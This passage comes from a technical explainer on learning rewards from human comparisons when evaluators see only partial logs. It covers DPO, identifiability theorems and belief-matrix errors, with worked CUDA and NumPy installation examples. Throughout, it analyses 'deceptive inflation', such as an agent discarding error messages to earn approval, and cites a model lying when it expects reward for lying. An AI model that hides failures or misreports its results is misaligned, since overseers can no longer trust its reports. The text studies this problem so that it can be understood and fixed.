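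A learner that adds up state rewards can't reproduce G_obs exactly in this task. Installing Python raises G_obs by 1 if a visible NumPy failure follows, but by 1 + 5p_D if the agent then stops, and no single reward for Python can equal both amounts. The threshold is exact only for a learner that can assign any value to each whole episode.

### Training without a separate reward model

Instead of fitting a reward model, some developers use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself so that preferred responses become more probable relative to rejected ones. DPO treats the increase in a response's probability over the starting model as an implicit reward, and puts the difference between the two responses' rewards into the logistic formula.

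Methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem because they learn from the same choices. Lang and colleagues show this through *inverse preference learning*, which includes DPO as a special case. Hejna and Sadigh, who introduced the method, proved that it converges to a policy that maximises an implicit reward matching people's choices as closely as possible. If those choices are based on partial observations, the corresponding return function is G_obs, and the same two failures follow.

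DPO normally also keeps the model close to its starting point, so the result may not have the highest possible J_obs. But the core of the proof only requires two policies, however they were produced, where one has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other. A developer could therefore compare a model before and after training without knowing the best policy. Emmons expected the same trade-off wherever a process maximises what people believe about the world, and Filan added that this needn't involve a machine that is trying to do so. People can also produce the trade-off by picking the system that looks best to them.

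### An evaluator who knows the policy

J_obs equals J in the unrealistic case from the previous section, where the evaluator is an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows the policy. Such an evaluator could get the average right without observing anything, by calculating the policy's expected return. In this case, Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are equal but not necessarily zero.

In the CUDA task, the evaluator would have to read the same silent log differently depending on the agent. The correct suspicion is 0 if the agent always stops after the drivers, and 1 if it always attempts the installation and discards errors. With these beliefs, the three policies in the first table get their true values of 1, 3.5 and 3.0. A single belief matrix can't achieve this because it contains only one p_H. Naive training still uses one G_obs to rank all policies, including those the evaluator has never watched.

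Training also changes the policy after the evaluator has formed their beliefs. An evaluator with a suspicion of 0.5 trains an agent that discards errors, and then there is a hidden failure behind every silent log. If the evaluator notices and raises their suspicion to 1, further training at p = 0.5 produces an agent that uses the ordinary command. This agent produces no silent logs, so the evaluator no longer sees any evidence for the suspicion.

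Filan described this as an equilibrium problem, in which the evaluator needs beliefs that will produce an agent for which those beliefs are true. Emmons and the other researchers had considered evaluators who choose their belief function for its effect on the trained agent, but had not analysed how training might reach a good equilibrium. In the CUDA task, a suspicion above 5/6 works as such a choice at p = 0.5, but no fixed suspicion works at p = 0.1.

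### Is it deception?

Lang and colleagues base their definition on one by Park and colleagues, who define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The rise in Ē⁺ represents the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs represents what the agent pursues instead of the truth. Neither condition depends on what the agent knows or wants. An agent meets the definition if it adds `2>/dev/null` at random, gets better feedback and does it again, even if it has no idea that an evaluator exists. Emmons told Filan that leaving out knowledge and intent was deliberate, and that the definition covers deception by trial and error.

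An evaluator's strange beliefs can make an innocent action count as deceptive. Emmons imagined a robot that opens a refrigerator door and an evaluator who concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He thinks the definition best fits ordinary usage when the policy results from optimisation. Training reinforces opening the door only if doing so earns approval, in which case the robot will keep doing it. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, which is about optimised policies, but a weaker one of the definition, which applies equally to untrained policies.

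Whether an agent counts as deceptive also depends on the reference policy. A robot that stands still leaves people ignorant of anything a more talkative robot would have told them, such as the names in a phone book. To avoid calling this deception, the researchers counted only people's errors about the return and compared the agent with the policy that does the task best. Filan pointed out that the best policy might still tell people a great deal as a by-product, so an agent that told them less could count as deceptive. The researchers had considered letting users choose any reference policy, but Emmons thought this made it too easy to get misleading results.

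Other accounts of deception require intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses structural causal games, diagrams of how decisions and chance events affect the players' payoffs. In its war game, one army defends its position so that the other will believe it is strong and not attack. This counts as deception because the first army intends that result and does not believe what the other side believes. The paper defines belief and intention by behaviour alone, so one can test for intention without looking inside a mind. For the CUDA agent, one could show the evaluator all errors whatever command the agent uses, let the agent learn this, and see whether it still discards them. If it did so out of habit, that would count against an intention to mislead.

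Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, take a position between these two. They don't require intention. Like biologists who study animal signals, they ask whether a signal leads the receiver to act on a misleading belief in a way that benefits the sender. Invented references that happen to please a user count as deception only if the pattern recurs, becomes more likely as the benefit to the system grows, and influences the receiver. But the receiver's belief has to differ from the *sender's* belief, so applying their test still requires some account of what the system believes. Lang and colleagues compare the evaluator's estimate with the truth, so they don't need such an account.

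These accounts also differ on the agent that skips NumPy. It makes no false statement, so definitions based on asserting falsehoods don't cover it. Chen and colleagues count strategic silence as a possible signal, and the agent's behavior clearly meets the definition of deceptive inflation. That definition even covers agents that conceal bad luck. In another example by Lang and colleagues, some episodes start in a bad state through no fault of the agent, which then gives up later reward to keep the evaluator from finding out.

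It is fair to call what such agents do to the evaluator "deceptive", but deceptive inflation is not evidence of a plan to mislead. Whether an agent has such a plan is a separate empirical question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports, for instance, that a model late in training lied much more readily when it believed the grader would reward lying. If an agent discards errors only because doing so has led to approval, showing the evaluator the errors removes the reason to discard them, but an agent that intends to mislead may look for something else to hide.

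## Theory: what can be learned when the evaluator's belief is known

Naive training fits the wrong choice model, so an obvious remedy is to fit the right one. Lang and colleagues analyze the best case for this remedy, where the learner knows the belief matrix B and the inverse temperature β exactly and has unlimited comparisons. In some tasks, the learner can recover every return up to a constant. In others, including the CUDA task, evaluators who want different things would make exactly the same choices, so no learning algorithm can tell them apart.

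### A loss function that includes the belief

To fit a reward model, a program adjusts the model's parameters θ until a loss function is as small as possible. In the usual loss, each comparison contributes −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the option the evaluator chose. The belief-aware learner keeps this loss but calculates P differently. If the evaluator chose the observation sequence o over o′, the comparison contributes

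−ln σ(β[(B·G_θ)(o) − (B·G_θ)(o′)])

where G_θ is the return function that the current parameters imply. The naive learner has G_θ(s) − G_θ(s′) in the square brackets instead.

The two learners therefore assign credit differently. Suppose that the evaluator in the CUDA task, with a suspicion of 0.5, prefers a silent log to a visible failure, and the silent log in fact hides a failed installation. The naive learner raises its estimate for hidden failures. The belief-aware learner raises its estimates for hidden failures and for stopping by the same amount, because the evaluator thought the two were equally likely. The formula doesn't include what really happened, so the belief-aware learner needs a record of the observations but not of the episodes.

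Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the loss is smallest exactly when the model correctly predicts the evaluator's choice probabilities for every pair of observation sequences. The proof assumes that every observation sequence appears in the comparisons and that the model can represent any reward function. For limited data, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds the error in a related model, where choices depend on the reward expected under an ideal Bayesian belief. Part of the bound shrinks with more comparisons, but the part due to inexact beliefs does not.

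### Return functions that fit the choices

A learner can predict every choice probability correctly and still be wrong about what the evaluator values. Lang and colleagues call a return function *feedback-compatible* if an evaluator with that return function, and the same B and β, would produce exactly the observed choice probabilities. The true return function G is always feedback-compatible, but other return functions may be too.

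Two terms from linear algebra describe these others. The *kernel* of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes to the returns that B maps to zero. If G′ is in ker B, adding G′ to the returns does not change the believed return of any observation sequence. Let Γ be the matrix that turns state rewards into returns by adding up the discounted rewards along each state sequence. The *image* of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of all return functions that some choice of state rewards can produce.

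Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues states that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is in both ker B and im Γ. They call this overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the *ambiguity*.

Every such G̃ fits the choices. Adding G′ changes no believed return. Adding c raises every believed return by c, because each row of B sums to 1. The differences between believed returns therefore stay the same, and the choices depend only on these differences.

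For the converse, suppose G̃ produces the same choice probabilities as G. The differences between believed returns are then also the same, so the believed returns under G̃ and G differ only by a constant c. This means that B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0, so G′ = G̃ − G − c is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because G̃ and G both come from state rewards, and giving every state the same reward produces a constant return.

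If B is the identity matrix, its kernel contains only zero, and the theorem reduces to the result of Skalse and colleagues for fully observed episodes. At the opposite extreme, when the robot hand is filmed from behind, there is only one film to compare, so every return function is feedback-compatible. Lang and Forré later derived the same ambiguity as a special case of their feature-based theory. They call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity.

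### What the choices leave open in the CUDA task

In the CUDA task, let r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, and let the installation succeed half the time. Suppose the evaluator considers the two commands equally likely after seeing a success message. If we add 10 to the return of a success with errors discarded and subtract 10 from the return of a success with the ordinary command, the believed return of the success message is still 11. State rewards can produce this change because the two successes are different states with their own rewards. The change therefore belongs to the ambiguity.

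The table compares the true returns with this alternative and with G_obs, the return function that the naive learner infers. It covers the episodes in which the agent installs the drivers first.

| | True returns | 10 moved between successes | G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Hidden failure | −5 | −5 | −2 |
| Visible failure | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Success, ordinary command | 11 | 1 | 11 |
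| Success, errors discarded | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| *Believed return of a silent log* | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| *Believed return of an error message* | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| *Believed return of a success message* | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| *Average return, ordinary command* | 3.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| *Average return, errors discarded* | 3.0 | 8 | 4.5 |

All three return functions give the same believed returns, and therefore the same choices. But when 10 is moved between the successes, hiding errors scores 8 and honest logging scores −1.5. A learner that chose this return function would train the agent to hide its errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator. Any amount can be moved without changing the evaluator's choices. If the installation succeeded only one time in ten, moving 10 would not make hiding errors score higher than stopping, but moving 50 would.

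The last column shows that the belief-aware learner can also make the naive learner's mistake. G_obs gives all episodes with the same log the same return, so averaging over those episodes leaves the return unchanged. An evaluator whose true returns were G_obs would therefore have the same believed returns as the actual evaluator. This holds whenever observations are deterministic and the evaluator considers only episodes that fit what they saw. The naive answer is then feedback-compatible if some choice of state rewards produces it, as one does in the CUDA task.

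This last step depends on a simplifying assumption by Lang and colleagues that the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and of a log that shows only the drivers. They assume this to keep the algebra short, and it makes little difference for naive training. But if the two suspicions differed, no state rewards would produce G_obs, and the choices would determine the returns of stopping and of hidden failures, leaving only the split between the two kinds of success undetermined.

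The choices do determine some averages. In an earlier example, the evaluator's prior over policies was that 20% of agents stop after the drivers, 40% use the ordinary command and 40% discard errors, which led to a suspicion of 0.5. With the true returns, this mixture averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 2.8. The other two columns also give 2.8. The evaluator's choices determine how good the expected agents are on average, but not which of them is best.

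### Why potential shaping is harmless

Potential shaping also changes rewards without affecting choices, but it shifts every return by the same constant, so the best policy doesn't change. The ambiguity that Lang and colleagues describe can change which policy is best because it affects the differences between returns.

Under a general criterion from Skalse and colleagues, missing information does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Comparisons of fully observed episodes meet this criterion when the aim is to find the best policy for the same environment. The CUDA task does not meet it, because the true returns are higher for the ordinary command, while the values in the other two columns are higher for discarding errors.

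Some ambiguity in the returns is harmless by this criterion. Suppose the installation program, not the agent, picked one of the two commands at random with equal probability. The agent could not choose between the two kinds of success, so the learner would need only their average return.

### How the NumPy task avoids ambiguity

In the NumPy task, the evaluator's choices determine all returns up to a constant, even though stopping after Python (a return of 1) and installing NumPy quietly (a return of 6) leave the same silent log. The evaluator can tell exactly what happened from any other log, which lets the learner work out the two hidden returns.

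Call the return of doing nothing 0. The choices show that trying to install NumPy without Python, which visibly fails, has a return of −1. The only difference between these two episodes is that one has a failure where the other has an idle step, so a failure is worth 1 less than an idle step. The choices also show that installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy has a return of 0. Replacing this failure with an idle step gives the episode in which the agent installs Python and stops, so its return must be 1. If p_D = 0.9, the silent log has a believed return of 5.5, and the return of the quiet success is

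(5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9 = 6

The calculation works for any p_D above zero. At zero, the evaluator never considers a quiet success, so they can't reveal how much they value one. When p_D is small, the result is sensitive to sampling errors. At p_D = 0.1, for example, the learner divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the silent log's believed return by ten.

The same reasoning fails in the CUDA task with equal suspicions. The empty log is also ambiguous there, so the learner cannot reliably determine the value of doing nothing.

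The result relies on the assumption that returns are sums of state rewards. State rewards cannot reproduce G_obs in the NumPy task, so a belief-aware learner can rule G_obs out. Without this assumption, the feedback would not determine how value is divided between stopping and quiet success, just as it does not determine how value is divided between the two kinds of success in the CUDA task. The assumption must also hold for the evaluator. If they mind a failed NumPy installation only half as much when Python is missing, the learner will infer a return of 0.5 for stopping after Python instead of 1.

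Timing can also distinguish events that look alike. In another example by Lang and colleagues, two hidden states produce the same observation but tend to last for different lengths of time, and the evaluator knows the policy. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms that the evaluator can't see into. At each step it stays in the workshop with probability 0.8 and in the storeroom with probability 0.2. If the agent is gone for one step, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that it was in the workshop. If it is gone for two steps, the chance is 50%. The two absences give the learner two different weighted averages of the rooms' rewards, which is enough to calculate both rewards. If the agent tended to stay equally long in each room, the evaluator would give each room 50% in both cases, and the learner could infer only the average of the two rewards.

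### Merged episodes and noisy signals

If observations are deterministic and some episodes look alike, B has fewer rows than columns, so its kernel is nonzero. In the CUDA task, B maps eight returns to five believed returns, so at least three independent changes to the returns leave the believed returns unchanged. For a Bayesian evaluator who considers every episode possible, a log that fits k episodes allows k − 1 such changes. The NumPy task has only one such change, and state rewards can't produce it.

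Noisy observations can be less of a problem. In the earlier example of a noisy signal, action a is worth −1, action b is worth 2, and the signal correctly identifies the action two-thirds of the time. The evaluator's believed return is 1 higher after a signal for b than after a signal for a. The learner knows that the evaluator gives b a probability of 2/3 after a signal for b and 1/3 after a signal for a, so this difference must be a third of the true difference between the actions, which is therefore 3.

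In theory, any accuracy other than 50% would be enough. But a signal that is 51% accurate would shrink the difference to a fiftieth of its true size, so the learner would have to multiply its estimate, including any sampling error, by fifty.

Lang and colleagues generalise this example. Let O be the table of probabilities that each state sequence produces each observation sequence. Suppose the possible observation sequences are the same as the possible state sequences, and a Bayesian evaluator gives every state sequence a nonzero prior probability. Then B is invertible exactly when O is, and in that case the choices determine the returns up to a constant.

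For O to be invertible, it is not enough that each episode has its own pattern of signals. In a counterexample by Lang and colleagues, three actions produce three signals with these probabilities:

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Action b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Action c | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Many signals from the same action would be enough to identify that action, but the signal probabilities for c are the averages of those for a and b. If the evaluator considers the actions equally likely beforehand, raising the returns of a and b by 1 and lowering the return of c by 2 doesn't change any believed return. So even with unlimited comparisons, a learner can't tell whether c is the best action or the worst.

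### When the learner doesn't know what the evaluator saw

If the evaluator watches events in the physical world, the learner may have no record of what they saw. The learner may then know only which episodes the evaluator compared, how likely each observation was, and how often the evaluator chose each episode. These choice frequencies are averages over everything the evaluator may have seen.

Theorem C.9 of Lang and colleagues gives conditions under which the learner can undo this averaging. If the kernel of O contains only zero, the choice probabilities for episodes determine the choice probabilities for observations. If the ambiguity ker B ∩ im Γ also contains only zero, the choice probabilities for episodes determine the returns up to a constant. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

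With the two-thirds signal and β = 1, the evaluator prefers an episode with action b to one with action a in 57.7% of comparisons. Let x be the unknown probability that they prefer a signal for b to a signal for a. Adding up the cases in which both signals are right, both are wrong, or the two are the same gives

(4/9)x + (1/9)(1 − x) + (4/9)(1/2) = 0.577

The solution is x = 0.731, which corresponds to a difference of 1 in believed return and thus a difference of 3 between the actions. A naive learner would infer a difference of only 0.31.

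Deterministic observations always satisfy the condition on O, because a learner that knows what happened can work out what the evaluator saw. But if several episodes look the same to the evaluator, B has a nonzero kernel, and the learner has to rely on the structure of the rewards. With noisy observations, B may be invertible, but the learner first has to undo the noise.

### Choosing among feedback-compatible returns

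If some ambiguity remains, the learner needs a rule for choosing among the return functions compatible with the feedback, and a bad choice can be worse than naive learning. In Example C.29 of Lang and colleagues, an agent can take action a, b or c. The evaluator can't tell a from b, which have the same value, but can recognize c, which is better. Suppose a and b are worth 0, c is worth 1, and the evaluator considers a and b equally likely when either occurs. The naive learner correctly infers 0, 0 and 1, so the agent picks c. A belief-aware learner could instead infer 4 for a and −4 for b, which fits the evaluator's choices just as well, and the agent would pick a.

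The naive learner in effect assigns equal returns to episodes that look alike. Such episodes happen to have equal returns in Example C.29, but not in Example D.4, the earlier case in which action c usually looks like b but occasionally slips and produces the outcome of a. Suppose the outcomes of a, b and c are worth 0, 2 and 10, c slips 10% of the time, and the evaluator considers the outcomes of b and c equally likely when they see one of them. The naive learner gives both outcomes a return of 6. Action b then scores 6 and action c scores 5.4, so the agent picks b, which is really worth 2, instead of c, which is worth 9.

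A naive learner fails here however the evaluator chooses. A belief-aware learner may succeed or fail, because returns of 6 + x for the outcome of b and 6 − x for the outcome of c fit the choices for any x. The true value of x is −4. The agent picks c only if the learner settles on a value below about −0.32, and the choices provide no evidence favoring such a value.

Lang and colleagues leave open how to find a safe return function among the compatible ones, or how to act conservatively without knowing which is right. One conservative rule would be to pick the policy with the highest average return that is guaranteed whichever compatible return function is true. In Example C.29, this rule correctly selects c. In Example D.4, it selects a policy that mixes b and c so that their two outcomes occur equally often, which guarantees about 5.7. In the CUDA task, with equal suspicions, the highest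 guaranteed average is 2.8, but to achieve it the agent has to imitate the mixture that the evaluator expected, and so discard error messages in 40% of episodes.

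## Theory: beliefs that are misjudged or have to be estimated

The belief-aware learner of the previous section is given the exact belief matrix B. In practice, a developer would have to guess B or estimate it from data. The evaluator's choices alone are not enough to estimate it, because they depend on beliefs and values only through the believed return B·G, and many different pairs of B and G have the same product.

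### Same choices, different values

In the earlier example, the signal is right two-thirds of the time, action a is worth −1 and action b is worth 2, so the evaluator's believed return is 0 after a signal for a and 1 after a signal for b. A second evaluator could have the opposite values, 2 for a and −1 for b, and wrongly believe that the signal names the wrong action two-thirds of the time. This evaluator expects ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 1 = 1 after a signal for b and 0 after a signal for a. At β = 1, both evaluators prefer a signal for b with probability 0.73. A learner can't distinguish them from their choices alone, so it can't infer whether the agent should take action a or action b.

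The NumPy task has the same problem, even though the choices there determine every return when the learner knows B. Suppose one evaluator values NumPy at 5 and gives a quiet success a probability of p_D = 0.1, so that the silent log has a believed return of 1.5. The believed return is also 1.5 for a second evaluator, who has p_D = 0.5 and values a quiet installation at only 1. Every other log has a single meaning, so the two evaluators can agree about all of those. But if the installation succeeds half the time, the default settings are best for the first evaluator (3.0 against 2.5 for `--verbose`), while `--verbose` is best for the second (2.5 against 1.0 for the default settings).

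If the evaluator's belief can be any probability distribution, we can learn almost nothing about the return function from the choices. The believed returns in this task run from −1 to 5, so any return function whose best and worst episodes differ by at least 6 can fit the choices. After we add a suitable constant to the function, some mixture of its best and worst episodes matches each log's believed return, and an evaluator whose beliefs were those mixtures would make the observed choices. If β is also unknown, the difference can be smaller than 6, because a larger β makes up for it. Only the assumption that the evaluator reads the logs correctly rules out most of these return functions.

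### Why simplicity does not help

The problem extends beyond beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and false beliefs. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. More observations wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the learner knows exactly how the person acts in every situation.

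A learner that prefers simple explanations can still settle on a planner that ignores the reward. Such a planner seems contrived, but it is very simple by the usual formal measure, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Given a description of the behaviour, it takes little more code to add a planner that always produces that behaviour and a reward of zero everywhere. It takes about as little to add a planner that maximises reward and a reward for doing whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account needs much more code, because it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

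They acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture, and it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language. Their other result about simplicity needs fewer assumptions. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, then so do the reversed planner and the negative of the reward function, and the second explanation is about as short as the first. The evaluator who thinks the signal is usually wrong is an example.

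People still routinely infer each other's wishes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour, and that a learner needs such assumptions too. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a plausible value or as approximately rational. A learner could assume that an evaluator who reads logs reasons by Bayes' rule from a known prior, or that the evaluator's values are known in some practice tasks. Researchers have tried both assumptions when inferring goals from people's actions.

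### Inferring beliefs and goals from actions

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, inferred an agent's goal from its path through a maze. Their method runs a model of planning backwards, so a goal is probable if an agent with that goal would have been likely to take that path. They assumed that the agent could see the whole maze, so its beliefs were correct and only its goal was unknown.

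Two years later, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, inferred beliefs and goals together. In their example, a hungry student can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides the other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, finds a Lebanese truck behind the building, and goes back to the Korean one. The best explanation is that he wanted the Mexican truck, which never appears, and thought it might be behind the building. The model finds this explanation by scoring every combination of initial belief and rewards:

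P(belief, rewards | path) ∝ P(path | belief, rewards) × P(belief, rewards)

Sixteen people watched such scenes and rated what the student wanted and what he had believed. The model's answers correlated with their ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For a version that assumed the student knew where all the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.67 and 0.11. This is good evidence about how onlookers reason, but it can't show that they were right, because the student was an animation with no beliefs to check.

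The student's path is also more informative than a choice between two logs. The model assigns a known penalty to each step of his detour, includes what he can see from each point, and assumes that he updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. Baker and colleagues still call the inference ill-posed. Someone who walks to a locked library may believe that it is open, or may need a book so badly that even a small chance of getting it justifies the walk.

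Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, let the agent be impatient as well as misinformed. In one example, a walker takes a long way round to a vegetarian café. The walker may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The method gives a distribution over all such explanations. If the walker firmly believed the noodle shop was open, they probably like it a lot, but if they thought it was closed, the path is no evidence of how much they like it, just as an evaluator with p_D = 0 reveals nothing about the value of a quiet success.

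In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues later inferred what the agent had perceived as well as its beliefs and desires. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out a joint inference over goals and beliefs, but simplifies it by again assuming that the agent knows its environment.

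Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study people with false beliefs about how their actions affect the world. They infer beliefs and rewards in separate steps. Their algorithm first uses a person's actions in tasks with known rewards to find the beliefs under which those actions would have been nearly optimal. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers the rewards in a new task. In a simulated grid world, this recovered accurate rewards. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this one.

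Knowing the rewards is not enough if there is only one practice task, because any action would make sense if the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, or assume that the person's beliefs resemble the truth. They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When the program replaced their commands with ones that would have the intended effect at the real speed, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. The players' real beliefs were unknown, so this result is only indirect evidence for the inferred beliefs. The belief models were also small, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks.

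The same idea could work for comparisons of logs. Suppose the evaluator in the NumPy task judges for a while by a stated score of 10 if NumPy works and 0 if it doesn't. If they prefer the silent log to a visible failure 73% of the time at β = 1, the silent log's believed score is 1, so p_D must be 0.1. This assumes the evaluator's beliefs and β stay the same when they return to judging by their own values.

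### When the learner's belief matrix is slightly wrong

A developer might know B approximately, from such practice tasks or from a general model of how people read logs. Theorem 5.4 of Lang and colleagues covers this case, provided that there is no ambiguity, so that the exact B would determine the returns. The learner uses B + Δ instead of B, where the error Δ has size at most ρ, and picks the return function G̃ whose believed returns under B + Δ come closest to the evaluator's actual ones, B·G. If ρ is small enough, then

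‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q(‖(r(B)ᵀr(B))⁻¹‖, ‖r(B)‖)

Here, r(B) is the belief matrix applied only to return functions that state rewards can produce, Q is a polynomial of degree five, and the double bars denote the size of a vector or matrix. For a given B and G, the possible error in the inferred returns is proportional to the error in B. Lang and colleagues derive a similar limit on how much true value the trained agent loses.

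Where the learner can match the believed returns exactly, (B + Δ)·G̃ = B·G, which rearranges to

(B + Δ)·(G̃ − G) = −Δ·G

The right-hand side is the learner's error in predicting what the evaluator would think of the true returns. The learner compensates by changing the returns, and the change has to be large if it barely affects the believed returns. In the NumPy task with p_D = 0.1, a learner that assumes 0.15 would expect the silent log to have a believed return of 1.75 instead of 1.5. To remove the extra 0.25, it has to lower the return of a quiet success by 0.25/0.15 ≈ 1.67.

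The table shows how errors of 0.05 in either direction affect the learner. As before, the installation succeeds half the time and r = 1, so the true return of a quiet success is 6 and `--verbose` is worth 2.5.

| True p_D | Assumed p_D | Inferred return of quiet success | Inferred value of default settings | Trained agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11 | 5.5 | default settings |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 4.33 | 2.17 | `--verbose` |
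| 0.9 | 0.85 | 6.29 | 3.15 | default settings |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 5.74 | 2.87 | default settings |

The inverse matrix in the bound reflects this difference. Its size is at least 1/p_D², which is about 1.2 at p_D = 0.9 but 100 at p_D = 0.1. The bound is therefore large when the returns depend on events that the evaluator hardly considers. At p_D = 0.1, the agent's choice changes as soon as the assumed value exceeds 0.125, so the developer would have to know the evaluator's suspicions very precisely. Theorem 5.4 covers only errors in B and assumes that the rest of the choice model is right, including β and the rule that people choose by expected return.

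### Why the theorem needs zero ambiguity

If ambiguity remains, the matrix r(B)ᵀr(B) has no inverse, so the bound doesn't exist. Even the smallest error in B can then lead to a large error in the returns.

In the CUDA task, for example, the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and a log that shows only the drivers, with p_H = 0.5 for both. Suppose the learner instead assumes 0.50 for one and 0.51 for the other. Unless hidden failures carry no penalty, the two logs should then differ in value by slightly more or less than the value of the drivers. The evaluator's choices show a difference of exactly the value of the drivers, so the learner infers that the penalty is zero for a hidden failure and 2 for a visible one.

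These are the rewards behind G_obs, the naive learner's answer. If the learner also treats the two kinds of success as equally good, it trains the agent to discard error messages. It would reach the same conclusion from assumed suspicions of 0.500 and 0.501, so a more accurate B wouldn't reduce the error unless the two suspicions were exactly equal. The mistaken B also makes the learner overconfident. With the right B, it could at least have calculated that it couldn't determine how bad a hidden failure was.

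### Calculating the belief from a model of the world

Zolnouri and Cayci's learner has recordings of observations and actions but not of the states. It estimates how the world works and calculates what a well-informed observer would believe. Reward learning then takes four steps.

The learner first fits a model of the transitions, T(s′ | s, a), and of the observations, P_O(o | s), using a form of *expectation-maximisation*. This method alternates between estimating the hidden states from the current model and adjusting the model to fit those estimates. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that if their version starts close enough to the true model, it approaches that model up to a sampling error.

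The second step is a *filter*, which updates the belief bₜ about the current state after each observation:

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ P_O(oₜ₊₁ | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

The sum predicts the next state, and the factor before it corrects the prediction, much as in the ideal evaluator's update in Lang and colleagues' model. But here the actions are recorded, so the learner needs no prior over policies. The filter also takes much less computation than a full belief matrix. With ten states and twenty steps, it needs a few thousand multiplications, while a row of B can have up to 10²⁰ entries.

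Suppose a program is either working or broken. At each step, a working program keeps working with probability 0.8, and a broken one recovers with probability 0.5. A status light shows the correct colour, green for working and red for broken, 75% of the time. An observer who initially believes there is a 50% chance that the program works predicts a 65% chance that it will work at the next step. A green light at that step raises this to 85%, and a red light one step later lowers it to 51%.

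In the third step, the learner uses these beliefs to describe each episode by a list of features. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, with unknown weights μ. The learner averages each feature over the belief at each step of the episode and adds up the averages. If the only feature is 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one, the averages for the two steps above are 0.85 and 0.51, which add up to 1.36. Finally, the learner fits μ to the comparisons with the usual logistic formula, using the difference between the two episodes' feature totals.

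### How errors in the model reach the reward

An error in the model affects every update. If the learner's model gives a working program a 0.9 probability of continuing to work, its estimate is 88% after the green light and 65% after the red one, instead of 85% and 51%. Part of the gap after the red light comes from Bayes' rule. The two predictions were 85% and 75% just before that light, and updating on it widened the gap from 10 points to 15.

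To limit this growth, Zolnouri and Cayci need a condition on two numbers. The first, κ_P, is the smallest overlap between the predictions for the next state from any two current states under the same action. In the example, the predictions are 0.8 and 0.2 from a working program and 0.5 and 0.5 from a broken one, so they share 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The second, κ_Φ, is the smallest overlap between the observations from any two states, here 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Strictly, both are minimums over all the models that the learner considers. The condition is

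α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

In the example, α = 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. A large κ_P means that the state of the world soon stops depending much on its past, so old errors in the belief fade. A large κ_Φ means that the observations are vague and can't magnify small differences much. If κ_P is at least 3/4, the condition always holds. If κ_P is 1/2, κ_Φ has to exceed 2/3.

Under this condition, the average error of the belief at step t is at most

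(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α) · c, where c = C(δ_w + ½(3 − 2κ_Φ)δ_θ)

The error of a belief is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. δ_θ and δ_w are the errors in the transition and observation parameters, and C is a limit on the size of the model's features. On average, each step adds at most c to the error and carries over at most α times the previous error. The total therefore stays below c/(1 − α), which is 4c in the example, however long the episode lasts. This bound applies to models in which each probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features, but a similar one holds for very wide neural networks.

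A further result limits the average belief error within an episode to some level ε, with high probability and for all episodes in the data at once. Theorem 6.9 turns this into a bound on the error in the learned weights. Apart from numerical constants and logarithms, it is

(1/k)√(d/N) + (1/k)(HF/√ζ)(1 + HFM)ε + M√ζ

N is the number of comparisons, H the number of steps in an episode, F the largest size of a state's features, and M the largest size allowed for the weights.

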